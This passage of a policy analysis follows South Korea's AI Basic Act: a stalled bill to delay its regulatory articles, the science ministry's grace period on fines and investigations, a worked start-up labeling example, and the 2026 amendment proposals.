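Five civil society organisations tried to influence that policy before the government announced it. They included People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Korean Progressive Network and the lawyers' association Minbyun, all of which had called for a stricter law in October. MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) reported on 27 June that the five had issued a joint statement criticising the government for putting the promotion of AI first. They asked for compensation procedures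 for people harmed by AI, limits on its use by public authorities and control of military AI. They were criticising the government's whole approach rather than Hwang's bill, but their demands ran counter to the bill.

The change of government had also made the bill less necessary, since the party could now have the science ministry treat companies leniently without a vote. In July, the new government's nominee for science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, supported the narrower step of suspending fines.

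Some in the party continued to consider a broader delay. At a conference the party hosted in Seoul that month, experts warned that the Act would stifle innovation and cause trade friction with the United States. Lawmakers and officials then debated whether to suspend key regulatory provisions and change the timetable, according to *South Korea AI law under pressure for revision amid growing concerns* (Yoo, 2025).

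The People Power Party doesn't seem to have introduced a rival bill on timing. Ko Dong-jin, a People Power Party lawmaker and former head of Samsung's mobile business, proposed a separate law with a regulatory sandbox, which would exempt AI companies from some rules or relax them. His bill and several others on AI stalled in the science committee, where the parties were fighting over the governance of public broadcasters. By November 2025, some of these bills had been waiting for almost a year, according to Asia Economy's *Despite Pledging an "AI Highway," Support Legislation Stalls*.

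That quarrel can't fully explain what happened to Hwang's bill, because the Assembly did amend the AI Basic Act at the end of December. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, reports that the amendment covered a reorganisation of the presidential AI committee, preparations for artificial general intelligence, and more support for innovation and vulnerable groups. This was the last convenient chance to change the starting date of Articles 31 to 35, and the governing party had the votes. The party kept the date, and the articles took effect with the rest of the Act on 22 January 2026.

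Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025) lists Hwang's bill as "under deliberation" and records no step after its introduction. The bill can stay pending until the Assembly's term ends in May 2028, unless someone withdraws it or the Assembly disposes of it. But the articles it was written to postpone are now in force, so lawmakers would have to suspend them to give companies the same relief.

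Since then the debate has moved from when the duties should apply to what they should require. Members introduced nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026. None of those that 안 describes would postpone the regulatory articles, and several would add to them. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, whose 2024 bill contained the principle "allow first, regulate later", now wants the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, wants companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Ahn Cheol-soo would divide the marking duty, so that developers add a machine-readable mark and service companies add a visible one.

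Companies are still asking for relief. The business daily Edaily reported that their complaints in July 2026 still included the criteria for high-impact AI. In October, the Korea Economic Association, which represents big business, proposed nineteen changes to the Act. The newspaper Busan Ilbo reported that one complaint was that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as a service for outside customers.

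## How the government held back fines and investigations instead

The science ministry gave companies relief, although its minister had first wanted the Assembly to do so. At his confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025, Bae Kyung-hoon told a lawmaker that he supported revising the AI Basic Act to suspend its fines before they took effect (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). This statutory deferral would have been much narrower than Hwang's, since every duty would still have started in January 2026.

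The ministry had changed its plan by 8 September, when it presented a draft of the enforcement decree to the presidential AI committee and announced a "guidance period" before any fines, without saying how long it would last. Officials who found a violation would begin with corrective orders and administrative guidance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. This mattered mainly for advance notice and the domestic agent, the two duties where the Act doesn't require an order before a fine.

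Start-ups were more afraid of investigations. The ministry had told them in April that the decree might allow exceptions, but they wanted to know the criteria and still worried about malicious complaints, as The Asia Business Daily reported.

At the science committee's audit on 29 October, Hwang brought up the burden on start-ups. She wanted three years' relief for them, and time for companies to correct a violation before being fined. Bae agreed that start-ups felt "significant pressure" from investigations and said he was considering a grace period for investigations as well as fines. According to Asia Economy, he had in mind a grace period of more than a year for fines.

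On 12 November the Ministry of Science and ICT opened the draft decree to public comment. Its announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), promised a grace period of at least a year without fines but did not offer relief from investigations. The ministry was still consulting on how the period would work. By the time the Act took effect, the ministry had extended the grace period to cover investigations too. Hwang had asked for three years for start-ups, and the ministry gave at least one year to everyone.

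### Why the ministry did not wait for an amendment

The ministry doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it dropped the amendment. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* offers the best clue. It quotes ministry documents from September 2025 as seeking an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". If officials thought they could get that effect on their own authority, they had little reason to ask the Assembly for it.

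They were also short of time. The ministry had meant to finish the decree by the end of June 2025 but didn't have a draft until September. The government promulgated the final version on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. An amendment to suspend the fines would have had to go through the science committee, where other AI bills were stuck. If the amendment had come late, companies would have risked fines for breaking rules that had been final for one day.

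Lee links the grace period to companies' calls for more time, the proposal to wait until 2029 and the delays to the EU's law. These explain why the government wanted to offer relief, but not why it chose a grace period over amending the Act. It probably did so partly because the ministry could make exceptions. An amendment that only delayed Article 43 would have protected every company from the Act's fines, whether it had forgotten a notice or its AI had killed someone.

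The Assembly acted in time, passing an amendment at the end of December that merged nine bills. The sponsors of those bills included Choi Min-hee and Lee Jeong-heon of the Democratic Party and Choi Bo-yoon of the People Power Party. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*, which relies on the ministry's announcement, dates the vote to 30 December, while DLA Piper gives the 31st. The 30th is more likely because the ministry was closer to the event.

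The amendment was mostly about promoting AI. State bodies must now give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, and the amendment provides grounds for exempting them from liability if those products cause damage. The state may help people who can't afford AI, and it must consider the views of disabled and elderly people when it plans AI policy. Most of these provisions took effect with the Act in January. Those that needed changes to the decree, including the purchasing rule, took effect on 21 July 2026.

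The amendment did not change when the regulatory articles, the investigation power or the fines would take effect. Its nearest thing to a new burden on companies was stronger protection for vulnerable groups in impact assessments, which the Act only asks companies to try to carry out. The amendment could probably also have suspended fines, but the ministry had already promised the grace period in November and no longer needed a clause to do so.

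### What the grace period covers

The ministry generally puts off fact-finding investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the U.S. Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. But the law's duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so the guide advises American companies to check their compliance before launching in South Korea.

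"Human-rights violations" could be read broadly. The Act defines high-impact AI partly by its effect on basic rights, so a strict official could treat a biased hiring tool as an exception and investigate its maker, while a lenient one could wait for a much more serious violation. The ministry's stated preference for "minimum regulation" suggests that it will be lenient, but no rule requires it to be.

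The policy rests on the minister's discretion under Article 40. The draft decree also lists two grounds for not investigating: the ministry already has enough evidence, or someone has complained for an improper purpose. The second ground addresses the start-ups' worry about malicious complaints, and it doesn't expire with the grace period. But only the grace period, which the ministry announced as a plan separate from the decree's provisions, would justify leaving a well-founded complaint uninvestigated for a year.

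The ministry has a weaker basis for holding back fines than for holding back investigations. Most fines depend on an order, so no fine can arise if the ministry doesn't investigate. But a company that gives no advance notice already meets Article 43's conditions for a fine, and the ministry is choosing not to collect it.

Some of the relief in the decree is permanent. Under the November draft, a service company has met its duties for high-impact AI if the developer has met them. Equivalent measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, also count. A company that asks whether its system is high-impact should get an answer within 30 days, or 60 if the ministry extends the deadline. That is a long wait for a start-up about to launch, but much shorter than the industry had feared.

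### One missing label under different rules

Suppose a start-up launches an image generator in March 2026 and lets users download the pictures without marking them as AI-made. The ministry's guidance accepts a logo or an on-screen notice for content that stays inside a service, but expects clearer labels on content that people can take elsewhere. The start-up could have used a visible mark, or an invisible, machine-readable one together with at least one written or spoken notice, as 조 (2026) explains in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. In April, a competitor complains to the ministry.

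The start-up is in breach of the Act as written. The ministry may investigate unless it decides the competitor only wants to cause trouble. After investigating, it may order the start-up to add the mark. The start-up risks a fine only if it ignores the order.

If Hwang's bill had passed, the start-up would have broken no rule, and the ministry could not have acted on the complaint before January 2029, even if the pictures were sexual fakes of real people. The criminal law on such fakes would still have applied to whoever made them. If only the fines had been deferred for three years, the start-up would have been in breach and subject to an order, but it could have ignored the order until 2029 without being fined.

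During the grace period, the start-up is also in breach, but the ministry will probably not investigate. It might refer the company to its help desk. If the pictures are sexual fakes, officials can treat the case as a human-rights violation and immediately begin the full process of investigation, order and fine. Otherwise, the start-up has until at least 22 January 2027 to mark its pictures. If they are still unmarked when the grace period ends, the ministry can investigate, but it must again issue an order before a fine.

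| | Act as written | Duties postponed to 2029 | Fines postponed to 2029 | Grace period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the start-up in breach in March 2026? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will the ministry investigate? | It may | It can't | It may | Only for serious harm |
| What if the start-up ignores an order? | Fine | No order is possible | No fine before 2029 | Fine, if there was an order |
| Who can change the end date? | – | The Assembly | The Assembly | The ministry |

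While it lasts, the grace period has nearly the same effect as Hwang's bill in an ordinary case like this one, though the two differ most when someone gets hurt.

### Is it a moratorium?

Writing about the September draft, Min argued that suspending the fines removed the threat that makes companies obey, and that a maximum of 30 million won was a weak threat anyway. He also objected to parts of the decree that don't expire. The ministry could have added new areas to the list of high-impact AI but chose not to, and it set the threshold for the safety duties ten times higher than the EU's. It also let service companies rely on the developer's compliance, which Min said relieved most businesses that use AI of any serious responsibility. He concluded that only the country's privacy law could still regulate AI effectively.

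He was premature in saying the grace period would last several years, since the ministry hadn't set a length and later promised only a minimum of one year. His main point holds up better, because the final policy went further than the one he criticised. It also held back investigations, and the ministry can't issue an order without one. "Moratorium" is still slightly too strong, because the ministry can act in the worst cases and end the policy at any time, but the word is accurate enough for a company that has caused no serious harm.

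Companies didn't regard the matter as settled either. In December 2025, after the ministry had promised a year without fines, the industry body Startup Alliance surveyed 101 South Korean AI start-ups, and 98 percent did not feel ready to comply, Lee reports. Start-ups had an interest in saying so, and the survey can't show how much work they had left. But an unprepared company is still in breach during the grace period. That could embarrass it in front of clients or investors who ask whether its product is legal, and it may fear this more than the fine.

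The government's own delays make this worse. The ministry published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March 2026 and another on the safety of very large systems in July. Neither was final by 29 October, when Busan Ilbo reported that the Korea Economic Association was urging the ministry to hurry. Companies were supposed to use the year to prepare, but for nine months of it they didn't have the final notices.

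The ministry has responded to such complaints by offering help. It opened a help desk, run through the Korea Software Industry Association, and planned to subsidise certification and impact assessments and to pay for expert advice. By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about the transparency duties and 117 about what counts as high-impact AI. Fewer than two enquiries a day is a small number for a whole economy, but they show where companies get stuck. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that opinions on what counts as a "significant" impact will differ, and that the government should define the term in the Act or in binding regulations, not in a notice.

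More advice may not be enough where the Act itself is unclear. At a forum on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, so it isn't an AI business operator and doesn't have to tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang didn't endorse this reading and wanted lawmakers to rule it out, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

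The Korea Economic Association, by contrast, wants to exempt in-house AI only if it isn't high-impact, so Kang's bank would still have duties. An amendment could satisfy both positions.

### What Democrats proposed in 2026

Democrats introduced at least four of that summer's nine amendments. Their amendments differ on how strict the rules should be.

Kim Woo-young's bill is the clearest attempt to lighten the Act's requirements. It would lift the labeling requirement when a company uses generative AI only for standard editing, or when the AI doesn't substantially change the data or meaning the user supplied. He said in The Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation* that a uniform rule doesn't fit the way people create things.

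He has a point about colour correction, which deceives nobody. But the examples of "simple" editing also included generating backgrounds, and a new background can change what a photograph appears to prove, for instance by placing a politician at a rally. If meeting either exception is enough, a company could call this standard editing and leave the picture unmarked even though its meaning had changed. The bill would be safer if an edit had to meet both conditions to go unmarked. The start-up in the example above would gain nothing from the bill, since its pictures are entirely AI-made.

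A bill that Kim Hyun and eleven colleagues introduced on 25 June would require companies to limit an AI agent's authority in advance and to manage the risk of security failures and malfunctions when it connects to outside systems. The Act covers little of this. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the November forum that when an agent takes many steps in a short time, investigators struggle to find the one that went wrong. He wanted companies to keep records for reconstructing accidents. He also wanted them to decide which actions need human approval beforehand, because checking afterwards may be too late and approving every step would defeat the purpose of an agent.

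Kim's bill covers part of this, since an agent without authority to make payments can't empty an account. The bill doesn't seem to settle who pays when an agent causes damage within its limits, which Jeong considers another gap in the Act. Jeong also warned against adding rules just because someone expects a problem, and asked for an assessment of the rules' social and economic effects first.

The other two Democratic bills matter less to most companies. Chae Hyun-il's bill would require public bodies to control access to their systems, prevent leaks of public data and carry out security reviews before using AI. 안 reports that Lee Hoon-ki's bill would state in law that companies may train AI on data that isn't personal information. Lee's bill would give companies more certainty about their data but wouldn't change their duties under the regulatory articles.

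None of these four would widen the definition of high-impact AI or divide the marking duty. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party proposed widening the definition to cover systems that assign tasks to workers or manage them after hiring. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would divide the marking duty. Start-ups had been asking for clearer responsibility since April 2025, when they complained that a video-editing firm might be liable if a film studio removed the AI mark. A bill to divide the duty was under committee review in late September.

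On 6 November the presidential AI committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing statutes before they write new ones, except on defence and security, which will get a separate law (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). When Kim Yong-min asked about this gap in the law in December 2024, the minister at the time gave him much the same answer.

### After January 2027

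By mid-November 2026 the ministry had apparently not said whether it would extend the grace period. In late October, Busan Ilbo still described it as lasting "at least" a year. On that wording, the grace period could end no earlier than 22 January 2027, and the ministry can continue it without announcing an extension.

The ministry's other plans make an abrupt end to the pause on fines and investigations unlikely, at least for high-impact AI. It is revising the guidelines that explain which systems qualify and what their operators must do. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish them by the end of June at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the work runs late, the ministry would have to either enforce Article 34 with criteria it was about to replace or wait, which seems more likely and easier to defend.

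The case for waiting is much weaker for AI labels. Companies have had guidance on labeling since January 2026, and adding a label costs little compared with running a risk management system. The EU made the same distinction. It postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, but its transparency duties took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, as the lawyer 이광욱 noted that month.

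Lee similarly argues that South Korea's government should let the grace period end and enforce the Act in phases, with higher fines. The ministry could phase in enforcement on its own, by investigating missing labels from January and leaving high-impact AI until the new guidelines are out. Raising the fines would take an amendment, and none of the Democratic bills from the summer seems to propose higher fines.
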